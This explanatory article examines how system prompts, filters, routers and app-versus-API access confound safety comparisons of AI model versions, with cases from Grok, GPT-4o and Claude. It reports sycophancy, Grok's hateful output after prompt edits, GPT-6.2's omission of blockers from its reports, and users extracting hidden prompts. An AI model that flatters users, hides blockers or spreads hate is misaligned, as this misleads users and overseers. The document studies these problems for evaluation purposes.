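# System prompts, moderation filters and app–API differences in comparisons of AI model versions

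## What a chatbot's name covers

The chatbot names ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google) each refer to a trained language model and the software around it. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, change only when the developer trains the model further or replaces it. The surrounding software includes instructions that users rarely see, filters on input and output, a component that chooses among several models, and tools such as web search. The developer can change any of these without changing the weights. A cross-version comparison puts the same prompts to two or more versions of a product or model. If it finds the newer version safer or less safe, the cause may be the weights or any of the surrounding parts.

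People can also reach a model in more than one way. A chat app is the developer's own consumer product, on the web or a phone, such as chatgpt.com or claude.ai. An API (application programming interface) lets outside programmers and researchers send requests to a model through code. A test's access surface is the route it takes to the model, which may be a chat app, an API, a third-party host or a local copy. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) report in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, yet researchers often collect evidence on capabilities and risks through APIs.

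Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* gives an early public example of Claude's API and its app disagreeing. The reporter, Aaron Gordon, asked Claude whether climate change is a hoax. Through the API, which Gordon's testing tool used, Claude declined to take a position: "There are reasonable arguments on multiple sides of this complex issue." On claude.ai, it emphatically rejected the idea that climate change is a hoax. Answers to questions about cold weather and electric cars differed in a similar way. Proof News published the piece on 9 April 2024, so it doesn't show how Claude answers now.

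Gordon attributed the gap to extra safeguards that companies put on their branded chatbots, and said both products used the same model. This explanation is plausible, but the article includes no test of it. Anthropic did not reply to questions about the controls on each product, and chance may explain part of the difference, since a model's answers vary from run to run. Anthropic also updated the API while Gordon was reporting the story. Before the update, the API had declined to advise a journalist on whether to accept a bribe; afterwards it recommended against accepting. An outsider could not tell which part of the product caused the difference between the chatbot and the API, or the change after the update.

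### One message through a chat app

Suppose a user sends a question in a chat app. Commercial platforms do not disclose their full request pipeline, so the order below is simplified, and some steps overlap in practice.

The app first attaches the user's account to the message, and the subscription plan alone can decide which model answers. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT in autumn 2026, the "Instant" option ran on GPT-6 Sol, except for Free and Go users, who got GPT-5.6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, also allows rules to vary with the user's age and the product, and mentions adaptations to local law. In mid-2026 OpenAI described extra safety checks that could run on every request from an account after a burst of risky-looking questions about biology or cybersecurity.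 Activity in Codex, the company's coding agent, could also trigger these checks in ChatGPT.

Next, a moderation filter may examine the message. The filter is a classifier or rule outside the main model that can block, replace or flag text. A router may then choose the model. In the GPT-5.5 version of ChatGPT, the fast Instant model could pass a request to the slower Thinking model. OpenAI noted that the app might not show this when the reasoning was short. Users could turn off the automatic switching.

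The app now assembles the text that the model will process, starting with the system prompt, a set of instructions that is usually invisible to the user and comes before the user's message. Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that every conversation on claude.ai and in the company's desktop and mobile apps starts with one. It typically gives the model a name, the current date and some product information, and it can also supply facts that the weights lack. For example, Simon Willison, a programmer who collects system prompts on a blog, reproduces a passage about Anthropic's suspension of two Claude models in June 2026, after the end of the training data. The passage states that "Claude knows about them only from this notice." Without the notice or web search, the same weights would have no information about the event.

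After the system prompt, the model receives the user's saved preferences, any memories from earlier chats, the conversation so far, and descriptions of the available tools with the syntax for calling them. If the conversation grows too long, ChatGPT cuts part of it, and the user may not know which part the model still receives.

The model turns all this into an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Among the model's settings, temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and a reasoning setting controls how much intermediate work the model does before answering. In a chat app, the developer chooses most of these settings.

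The model may request a tool, such as a web search, before it answers. A program runs the search and adds the result to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a final reply. A single question can therefore involve several runs of the model, and the web pages retrieved between runs may change from day to day.

An output filter may then check the reply and withhold it. Finally, the app renders the formatting, adds citations and displays the text.

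### The same message through an API

A caller who sends the question by code skips some of these steps and takes charge of others.

| Step | Chat app | API |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Plan, region, age and recent activity can affect the answer | The organisation's access rights and recent activity can affect it |
| Choice of model | Plan, menu and router decide | The caller names a model |
| System prompt | The developer writes it | The caller writes one or sends none; the developer may add hidden text |
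| Memory and history | The app adds them | Absent unless the caller supplies them |
| Tools | Often on by default | Usually off until the caller asks for them |
| Sampling and reasoning | The developer's defaults | The caller sets some values; the developer fixes others |
| Filters | The developer runs them | The developer may still run them; the caller can add more |
| Display | Formatted text, links, citations | Raw text or data |

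The clearest difference between a chatbot app and its API is that the API leaves out the consumer system prompt. Anthropic's updates to the prompt on claude.ai, for example, do not apply to its API. But an API can also add instructions to the model. OpenAI reserves the right to insert system messages into API requests and acknowledges that callers may not be aware of them. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, found one by sending GPT-5 only the words "current date". The model returned the correct date, which its weights could not have held. When Willison added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it still gave the date, but in French, so the caller's prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

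Filters can also apply to API requests. OpenAI sorts API requests to GPT-5 by risk, and an organisation that keeps sending high-risk requests first receives errors and a warning, then loses access, usually after seven days. When OpenAI blocks a request on cybersecurity grounds, the caller may receive an error code, sometimes in the middle of an answer. Researchers have to decide whether to count that as a refusal, since the model itself may have been answering. Safety studies send many dangerous-looking prompts, so an account may face stricter checks at the end of a study than at the start.

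The caller doesn't control every setting either. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't accept a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. A separate monitor can also stop its agent work for review. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has a variable reasoning mode that is always on, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

The model name in an API request can be a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is an identifier, often containing a date, that the developer promises will keep pointing to the same model. An alias is an identifier whose underlying model the developer can replace. OpenAI's *chat-latest* is an alias for a model currently in use in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated what it points to four times between June and November 2026. A name without a date can be either kind. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5"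 is an alias for the most recent dated version, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot.

Even a snapshot does not keep everything constant. Anthropic promises not to change a snapshot's weights, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how its systems encoded images for them and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Someone who tested image understanding on 23 September and again on 26 September would have seen an improvement even though the model name had not changed.

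### The result as a function of the configuration

The full set of layers and settings in force when an answer was produced is its configuration. Let S be the result of a test, for instance the share of harmful requests that end without a harmful answer. Then

S = f(weights, system prompt, filters, routing, tools, settings)

where "settings" takes in the sampling and reasoning values as well as account matters such as plan and region. If a router is at work, "weights" stands for the weights of all the models it can choose. Because answers vary between runs, S is best read as an average over many of them.

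A comparison of two versions measures the difference between two values of f. Write w for the weights and c for everything else. An ordinary before-and-after test gives

f(w₂, c₂) − f(w₁, c₁)

and this mixes the effect of new weights with the effect of everything that changed around them. To isolate the weights, the tester needs

f(w₂, c) − f(w₁, c)

with the same c on both sides. Gordon's climate question compared two access surfaces, so c certainly differed, and w may have differed too. The repeated bribery question stayed within the API and came closer to a test of the weights, although Gordon had no way to confirm that Anthropic had changed nothing else.

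Wang and colleagues divide the path from prompt to answer into nine layers and state how far they could control each one when comparing chat apps with APIs. They could send identical text, use accounts on the same plan, and switch off memory and, in most cases, tools. They could only approximate the hidden system prompts, using publicly circulating copies. They could not observe the servers' internal workings or the exact weights behind each answer. They conclude that researchers cannot tell a new model from revised instructions or some other change unless they can intervene on particular layers.

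Even when two model versions are compared with the same system prompt, filters and other components, the result can depend on which ones are chosen. A new version may follow a cautious system prompt more closely than the old one did, yet behave no differently from it without a system prompt. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that the parts of an AI system can strengthen, weaken or cancel one another, so testing each part alone misses some of the behaviour. They imagine a workplace support chatbot that receives the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier labels the combination a crisis, and the system files a formal report. The report is out of proportion to the message, even though each component worked as intended.

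A version comparison can measure changes in the model or changes in users' exposure to harmful answers, and the two results can point in opposite directions. In an invented example, the old model refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests and has no output filter, so users receive 30 harmful answers. The new model refuses only 60, but a new filter catches 30 of the remaining 40, so users receive 10. Testing the chat app would show harmful answers falling from 30 to 10, while testing the two models without the filter would show them rising from 30 to 40. Both results are correct, so a headline of just "the new version is safer" or "the new version is less safe" would mislead.

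Researchers who want to compare the models themselves need to test two snapshots under identical instructions, tools and settings, and count any filter errors separately. To measure what people are exposed to, they need to test the chat app as people use it, with its default settings on and every change by the developer left in. They should also record the plan, region and date of this second test, since "ChatGPT" was not the same product for a Free user and a Pro subscriber even on the same day. Researchers can go back to an old API snapshot until the developer retires it, but they can't go back to an old version of the chat app once the developer has replaced its prompt, filters or models, so they have to measure exposure at the time.

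## System prompts: how they work and what happens when only they change

A developer can change a chatbot's behaviour by editing a few sentences of its system prompt, without any training.

### How a system prompt influences the model

The model receives the system prompt and the conversation as a single sequence of tokens. Short markers label each part with a role, such as system, user or tool. The same weights process the whole sequence, so the model can distinguish a developer's instruction from a user's only by its label, position and content.

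Models learn to prioritize the system prompt through training. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on examples of conflicting instructions so that it would follow system messages over user messages. This worked far better than simply stating the ranking in the system message. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that stating the ranking in writing brought no noticeable improvement. Llama 3.1 70B averaged below 20 points with or without the statement.

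*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one way to train a model to put the system prompt ahead of conflicting user requests. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrote half of the user prompts so that they conflicted with the system prompt. The model in training earned a reward only if it followed the system prompt, rejected the conflicting part of the request and still helped with the rest. For instance, if the system prompt required English and the user asked for a summary in French, the right reply would be a summary in English.

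This training makes obedience more likely, but not certain. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. The probability of a whole reply y can be written as

P(y | p, u; w)

where p is the system prompt, u is the user's message with the earlier conversation, and w is the weights. Editing p changes the probabilities of all possible replies at once. Nothing inside the model then checks the finished reply against p. A model can still give too much weight to the user's request, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out, and answer an unsafe question that the system prompt rules out.

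Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured how loosely system prompts can control a model's answers. System prompts that put refusal first raised the share of refusals from 15.5% to 20.8%, compared with prompts that had other priorities. Prompts that favoured clarifying questions raised the share of those questions from 32.3% to 47.4%. Many of the requests were harmless, so a perfect model would not have refused them all. Still, the prompts clearly influenced the answers without fully determining them.

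### The same weights under different prompts

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial models through their APIs, a larger and a smaller one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They told each model that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, such as Christians, socialists or people with a chronic illness. This information was in the system prompt in one condition ("You are talking to ...") and came from the user in another ("I am ..."). The model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups. The researchers set the temperature to 0 to keep random variation low.

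A sentiment classifier scored how negative each description was. For each group described, the researchers took the gap between the most and least negative descriptions across audiences, then averaged these gaps. A high average means how negatively the model described a group depended heavily on who was supposedly asking. The table gives the average for the system-prompt condition minus the average for the user-message condition.

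| | GPT-4o family | Claude 3.5 family | Gemini 1.5 family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | −0.003 | 0.227 | 0.062 |
| Larger model | 0.127 | 0.335 | 0.197 |

Five of the six models varied their descriptions more when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater for the larger models. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who claim to be moderate but keep an unjust economy in place. When the user said this in a message instead, it described centrists neutrally, as people who draw on both left and right.

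In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios about scarce resources, such as organ transplants. In five of the six models, information in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than the same information in a user message.

However, the study does not isolate the effect of position. The system-prompt version also included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", which the user version lacked, so some of the difference may come from that instruction. This matters less for a comparison of product versions because, whatever the cause, the same weights gave different answers under a different system prompt.

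Refusals also depend on the system prompt. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports a test of the open model Qwen3.5-27B on XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe requests that look dangerous and 200 similar requests that are unsafe. Without the study's system prompt, the model refused 59.0% of the unsafe requests and 13.2% of the safe ones. With the prompt, it refused 78.5% of the unsafe requests and 24.0% of the safe ones, or 39 more correct refusals and 27 more mistaken ones.

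A rise in refusals can mean that a model has become better at recognising danger or merely quicker to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated the two with signal detection theory, a method common in psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

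d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means that the model refuses more of both.

The study tested 72 system prompts on 13 models, combining eight priorities with three levels of detail and writing each combination in three ways. The average c fell from 0.553 under prompts that put answering first to 0.302 under prompts that put refusal first, and c fell in all 13 models. At a typical d′ of 2.36, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 73% to 81%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. After accounting for the other factors, the prompt's priority explained 29% of the remaining variation in c and 8% of that in d′. More detailed instructions also lowered c but had no reliable effect on d′.

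The same formulas give similar results for the Qwen figures. The special prompt raised d′ only from 1.34 to 1.50, while c fell from 0.44 to −0.04, so most of the apparent gain in safety came from a greater tendency to refuse.

The evidence on the newest models is weaker. To limit costs, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests each in this analysis. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled the replies, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 replies from these three models. The main result still held when the researchers compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests.

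Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them against the evidence, can change even more. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 390 scenarios where a simulated user put pressure on the model over five messages. It ran each scenario under an ordinary system prompt and again under one that told the model to put accuracy first. The second prompt cut the failure rate of GPT-6 Astra from 27.4% to 3.1% and that of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 64.4% to 7.4%. Repeating the test moved the rates by only 3 to 5 percentage points.

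In this test, the prompt mattered more than the model. The worst result under the accuracy prompt, 22.3% for Kimi K3, was better than the best result under the ordinary prompt, 26.2% for Grok 4.6.

The accuracy prompt also made the models colder. In 110 further scenarios, Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether the models acknowledged what users had shared about their feelings and circumstances. The failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, cut sycophancy to 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 24.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash without making them colder. The researchers tuned this prompt by hand to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

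For this reason, some evaluators now give every model the same system prompt. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals on biology questions, did this for all 19 of its models. In pilot runs without a system prompt, the models differed more in how they handled harmless questions. *RefusalBench* also rejected a sentence that credited the model with expertise in biosafety, because it might have made the models more permissive.

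Most of these experiments used short prompts written for research. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reports a test with a real one, comparing xAI's published Grok 4 system prompt with a copy edited to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The paper finds that its method of auditing ideological bias still appears to work on a prompt of that length, but the test used only this pair of prompts.

### Grok, May to July 2025

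xAI, the developer of Grok, has had several prompt failures in a live product. They resemble the experiments, except that outsiders could not see or control what else changed.

On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. In a statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI called the edit unauthorised and said it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects, including a baseball player's salary. The replies then stopped, and many were deleted.

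Researchers who queried the X bot that day would have recorded that "Grok" raised a racial conspiracy theory unprompted and could not keep to the question. Researchers who used the API would probably have found nothing unusual, since xAI's statement concerned only the bot on X. Anyone who collected the bot's posts a week later would have missed the deleted ones.

xAI did not say who made the edit. Grok gave one user what it presented as the altered text, but as Platformer warns, chatbots can invent such things. A similar edit in February had briefly stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. After the May incident, xAI said it would publish its prompts.

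The July failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated software that feeds the Grok bot on X and the update restored old instructions. The bot then posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was active for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

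xAI looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts one at a time to see which of them matter. It identified three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another asked it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. None of them mentioned Jews or Hitler. By xAI's account, they made the bot put engagement ahead of its other values and repeat the leanings of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

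xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying language model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. The ablations are good evidence for this, because they changed the prompt and kept the rest of the system the same. But xAI's statement listed the passages without saying how often each produced bad answers. An outsider would also have had another explanation to consider, since Musk had announced an improved Grok a few days earlier.

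A study run on the morning of 8 July would have recorded an extreme safety failure under the name "Grok". The same study run a day earlier would have missed it, and by the evening of 8 July the bot was no longer replying. The choice of test questions would also have affected the result, because a benchmark of stand-alone questions could have understated the problem if the bot copied the tone of a thread.

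In a third case a few days later, the new Grok 4 often searched X for Musk's views before answering when users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject. Its system prompt did not tell it to do this. Willison thought the most likely explanation was that the model inferred whose opinion to consult from who made it, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The response also depended on the wording of the question. "Who do you support" led to a search for Musk's posts, while "Who should one support" led to a more detailed answer with a range of sources.

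By 13 July xAI had added a comment to the prompt saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". By 15 July it had changed the prompt to require that answers come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) also reproduces a change for a related fault, in which Grok 4 searched the web when asked for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" story. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, and later extended it.

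Two studies of Grok 4's opinions, one run on 11 July and the other on 16 July, could therefore have disagreed even though both tested "Grok 4" with search switched on. xAI had announced a change to the prompt and said that the model still needed fixing, but the second team might have concluded that xAI had retrained the model to be more independent of its owner. Unlike the failures on X, the prompt change had no end date, so the later study would have measured the product's new normal behaviour.

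### GPT-4o, April 2025

The best-known sycophancy failure in ChatGPT began with a change to the model's weights. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had trained the model further and, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

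The repair took two steps. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began to restore the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Three tests of GPT-4o in ChatGPT within five days would have met three different configurations:

| Day of the test | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 26 April | Updated model | Before the emergency edit |
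| Early on Monday 28 April | Updated model | After the emergency edit |
| Wednesday 30 April | Earlier model | OpenAI did not specify |

The change from Saturday to early Monday comes closest to a test of the prompt alone. OpenAI wrote that the edit was meant to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". However, it had no release test for sycophancy at the time and gave no figures for either step. Someone who first tested the updated model on Monday morning would probably have underestimated how sycophantic it was without the new prompt. During the rollout and the rollback, two users could have received different weights on the same day.

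A successful prompt fix does not show that the prompt caused the problem. In this case, outsiders at first wrongly blamed the system prompt. An OpenAI employee wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the edit. The old one asked the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old line was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been there for much longer.

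### GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, November 2026

OpenAI has since added instructions to reduce a problem in new models from the start. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November 2026, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under the heading "Blocker Deception". According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also by OpenAI, instructions added in Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

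A programmer who uses GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex benefits from those instructions, but a company that builds its own agent on the API may not, unless it writes similar ones. Researchers comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra might therefore find little or no increase in omissions inside Codex, but a clear increase when they test the two models without the added instructions.

### How a prompt change can hide or mimic a change in the model

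The results of Pulipaka and colleagues show how large the error could be. Suppose a chatbot's old version behaves like GPT-6 Astra under the ordinary prompt and fails 27.4% of the sycophancy scenarios, while its new version behaves like Gemini 3.8 Flash under the prompt for accuracy and warmth and fails 24.9%. The difference is within the variation between repeated runs, so a before-and-after test would show no change, even though the new version would have failed 64.4% of the scenarios under the ordinary prompt.

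The opposite error is just as easy to make. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy score fell from 64.4% to 7.4% with no change in its weights. A researcher who knew only the product's name and the two test dates could report that the developer had trained a much less sycophantic model.

A fix in the prompt is also less reliable than the result suggests. It works only where the developer uses that prompt, and a persistent user may still get around it. A later edit can remove it by mistake, much as xAI's update in July 2025 restored instructions the company had retired.

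The speed of a change is only weak evidence of its cause. Two computer scientists suspected the system prompt in the May Grok incident partly because editing it is a quick way to change a bot's output. But OpenAI replaced the weights behind GPT-4o in about a day, since it already had the earlier model. The pattern of refusals isn't decisive either, because although a prompt edit often raises correct and mistaken refusals together, further training can do the same.

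When a developer retires the old model, researchers may be unable to determine why the new one behaves differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July, in conversations about abortion. Grok 4.3 took positions earlier and was more likely to answer conservatives. The data show that Grok's behaviour changed between the releases, but "not why", and researchers can no longer query Grok 3 to find out.

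## What developers have published about their system prompts

Dated copies of the system prompts would partly resolve a case like Grok's by showing whether the instructions changed between the two releases. Anthropic has kept a public log of its prompts since 2024, and xAI opened a repository for its prompts in 2025. Most other large developers publish nothing comparable.

### Anthropic's log

Anthropic announced its log on 26 August 2024. The company would record changes to the default system prompts on claude.ai and in its mobile apps, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. The first entries, for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were all dated 12 July 2024, as Willison noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024). The prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet told the model to respond as if it could not recognise anyone's face.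 Willison wondered whether the same model might do better with faces through the API, where this instruction did not apply.

By September 2026 Anthropic had divided the log into an index and a separate page for each model. The page for Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has the original prompt of 15 October 2025 and a revision of 18 January 2026, as Willison (2026) describes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. The log still covers only the consumer apps and leaves out Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and Claude Cowork, its agent for office work.

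By late November 2026, the index also stated that Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with web search turned on, use unpublished versions. An earlier wording of the index did not mention these other versions, so a reader could easily have assumed that every chat used the published prompt.

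### xAI's repository

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, after the unauthorised edit of May 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, described the contents in November 2025. They included the prompts for Grok 4 on grok.com and X, for Grok 3, for the bot that replies to posts on X, and for a feature that explains posts.

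The repository also contained "prefix prompts" that xAI inserts ahead of requests to Grok models on its API. As with GPT-5, the model may therefore receive a system prompt even when the developer sends none.

GitHub records the date of every edit, so outsiders can track changes to a prompt from day to day. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) follows the prompt for the "Ask Grok" feature in July 2025. On 9 July xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On 12 July it added a similar instruction, and on 15 July it added the requirement for "independent analysis".

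However, the repository missed at least one important instruction. Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the history of the published prompts doesn't include one of the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, which was about not being afraid to offend politically correct people. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it went live.

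The repository is also out of date. xAI updated other repositories in September 2026, but its GitHub page that month listed this one as last updated on 18 November 2025. The Future of Life Institute puts the last update in December 2025. xAI has since released newer models, including Grok 4.6, and at least some of its prompts have probably changed.

### The other developers

In its November 2025 assessment, the Future of Life Institute found no transparency about the system prompts of frontier systems at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

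The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine developers and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, again found no disclosure of system prompts for the deployed models of those six companies, and none for the French developer Mistral. It credited only Anthropic and xAI with publishing prompts. In April 2026, Willison had called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products.

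The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) pointed out that whoever hosts a model with downloadable weights can choose its system prompt. The leading models of Meta and DeepSeek had downloadable weights at that time, but neither company disclosed the system prompt on its own hosted service. A researcher could therefore compare two DeepSeek models under identical instructions on a local machine, but could not reproduce what users of DeepSeek's app received.

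The institute's standard for full transparency requires a developer to release the exact prompts in its deployed systems, keep a version history, and explain how and why it made its main design decisions. Anthropic's log provides a version history but not all of the exact prompts.

### How complete the published texts are

Tool descriptions are the largest known omission from published system prompts. In May 2025 Anthropic published the prompt for Claude 4 without them, as Willison (2025) showed in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*. A leaked copy began with the published text and then described each tool, with 6,471 tokens on web search alone. The search section explained how to search but also restricted what Claude could say, for example by banning it from quoting song lyrics in any form.

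Omissions like this can lead researchers to misdate a rule. In September 2026 the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 gained a long section against reproducing lyrics, poems and passages from books. Someone who relied on the log would conclude that the ban on lyrics was new, but the leaked search instructions had included such a ban more than a year earlier. Between those dates, a request for lyrics might have produced different answers depending on whether web search was on.

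A rule can also stay in force after it disappears from the log. The published prompt for Claude Fable 5 let the model end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't include this rule. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described a detailed procedure for ending chats and attributed it to extra blocks of text that depend on which features are on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that other versions of the prompt exist.

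Developers can also add other unpublished text partway through a conversation. Anthropic's prompt page for Claude Fable 5 (2026) tells the model that Anthropic may send it reminders or warnings when a classifier detects something or another condition applies. The page names six, including one on cybersecurity and one on ethics, but does not give their wording. Safety tests are especially likely to trigger these messages.

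In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) gathered 407 system prompts from four public collections, covering 62 companies. Only 31 were official texts, all from Anthropic, and the rest were leaks or reconstructions. For five Claude models, the researchers could compare a published prompt with a leaked one. The last column gives the share of five-word sequences in the published prompt that also appear in the leaked copy.

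| Model | Words published | Words leaked | Published text found in leaked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Average | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

On average, the leaked prompts were 6.6 times as long as the published ones. For four of the five models, they contained most of the published text, which suggests that these leaks are largely genuine. The share was low for Sonnet 4.6. That leaked copy may be inaccurate, or it may come from a chat that used one of Anthropic's unpublished versions.

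The researchers also divided each prompt into blocks and used a keyword classifier to label each block with one main purpose. Safety policy made up 34.5% of the words in the published prompts but only 8.9% in the leaked ones. Text about tools and procedures made up 17.1% of the published prompts and 57.2% of the leaked ones. These figures are approximate, since the classifier was right on only 35 of the 48 blocks checked.

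The full leaked prompts contain more safety text than the published ones, although it makes up a smaller share of the total. Multiplying the average lengths by the average shares gives roughly 1,800 words of safety policy in a leaked prompt and 1,060 in a published one. The share is smaller because leaked prompts contain far more tool text, about 11,600 words compared with about 530. Even a small share can have a large effect, since one sentence can determine whether the model refuses a request.

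### Leaked prompts as evidence

For ChatGPT, Gemini and most other products, leaked copies are the main source on the consumer prompt. People usually obtain them by getting the model to repeat its instructions. The model may omit, paraphrase or invent passages, or return the wrong prompt. After a user tried to extract the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, Willison noted that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search.

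A second, independent copy of a prompt would help catch such errors, but one is rarely available. Of the 407 files that Patsakis and colleagues studied, 341 had no near-duplicate in another collection. Even two matching copies would not show which users received the prompt or when the developer introduced it.

These problems are greater for comparisons over time. Patsakis and colleagues compared each prompt with the next and counted the words added and removed, so a replaced word counts twice.

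| Series of prompts | Source | Average words added or removed per step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | Anthropic's log | 1,319 |
| Claude Opus | Anthropic's log | 1,424 |
| Claude | Leaked copies | 15,049 |
| ChatGPT | Leaked copies | 9,632 |
| Grok | Leaked copies | 1,940 |

The leaked Claude series changed more than ten times as much from one prompt to the next as the official ones. Part of the difference may come from how people collect the leaks. If one person copies a prompt with web search off and another copies the next version with it on, thousands of words of search instructions will look new. An incomplete copy followed by a complete one also makes old text look new. Patsakis and colleagues therefore treat the leaked series as evidence of how unstable the leaks are, not as a direct record of changes in the product.

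The official log probably understates changes to the prompts because it leaves out the tool sections. In the leaked Claude series, the largest change was from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, which added 16,946 words, 10,262 of them about tools. Anthropic may have rewritten its tools for the new model, or the second copy may have come from a chat with more features turned on, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change was real.

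Leaks are more useful when an official text confirms part of them. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) compared the Fable 5 prompt with a leaked copy of its successor and found that the new version dropped a paragraph telling Claude not to encourage over-reliance or ask users to keep talking. Willison's comparison of the published prompts shows the same deletion, so the change is well established.

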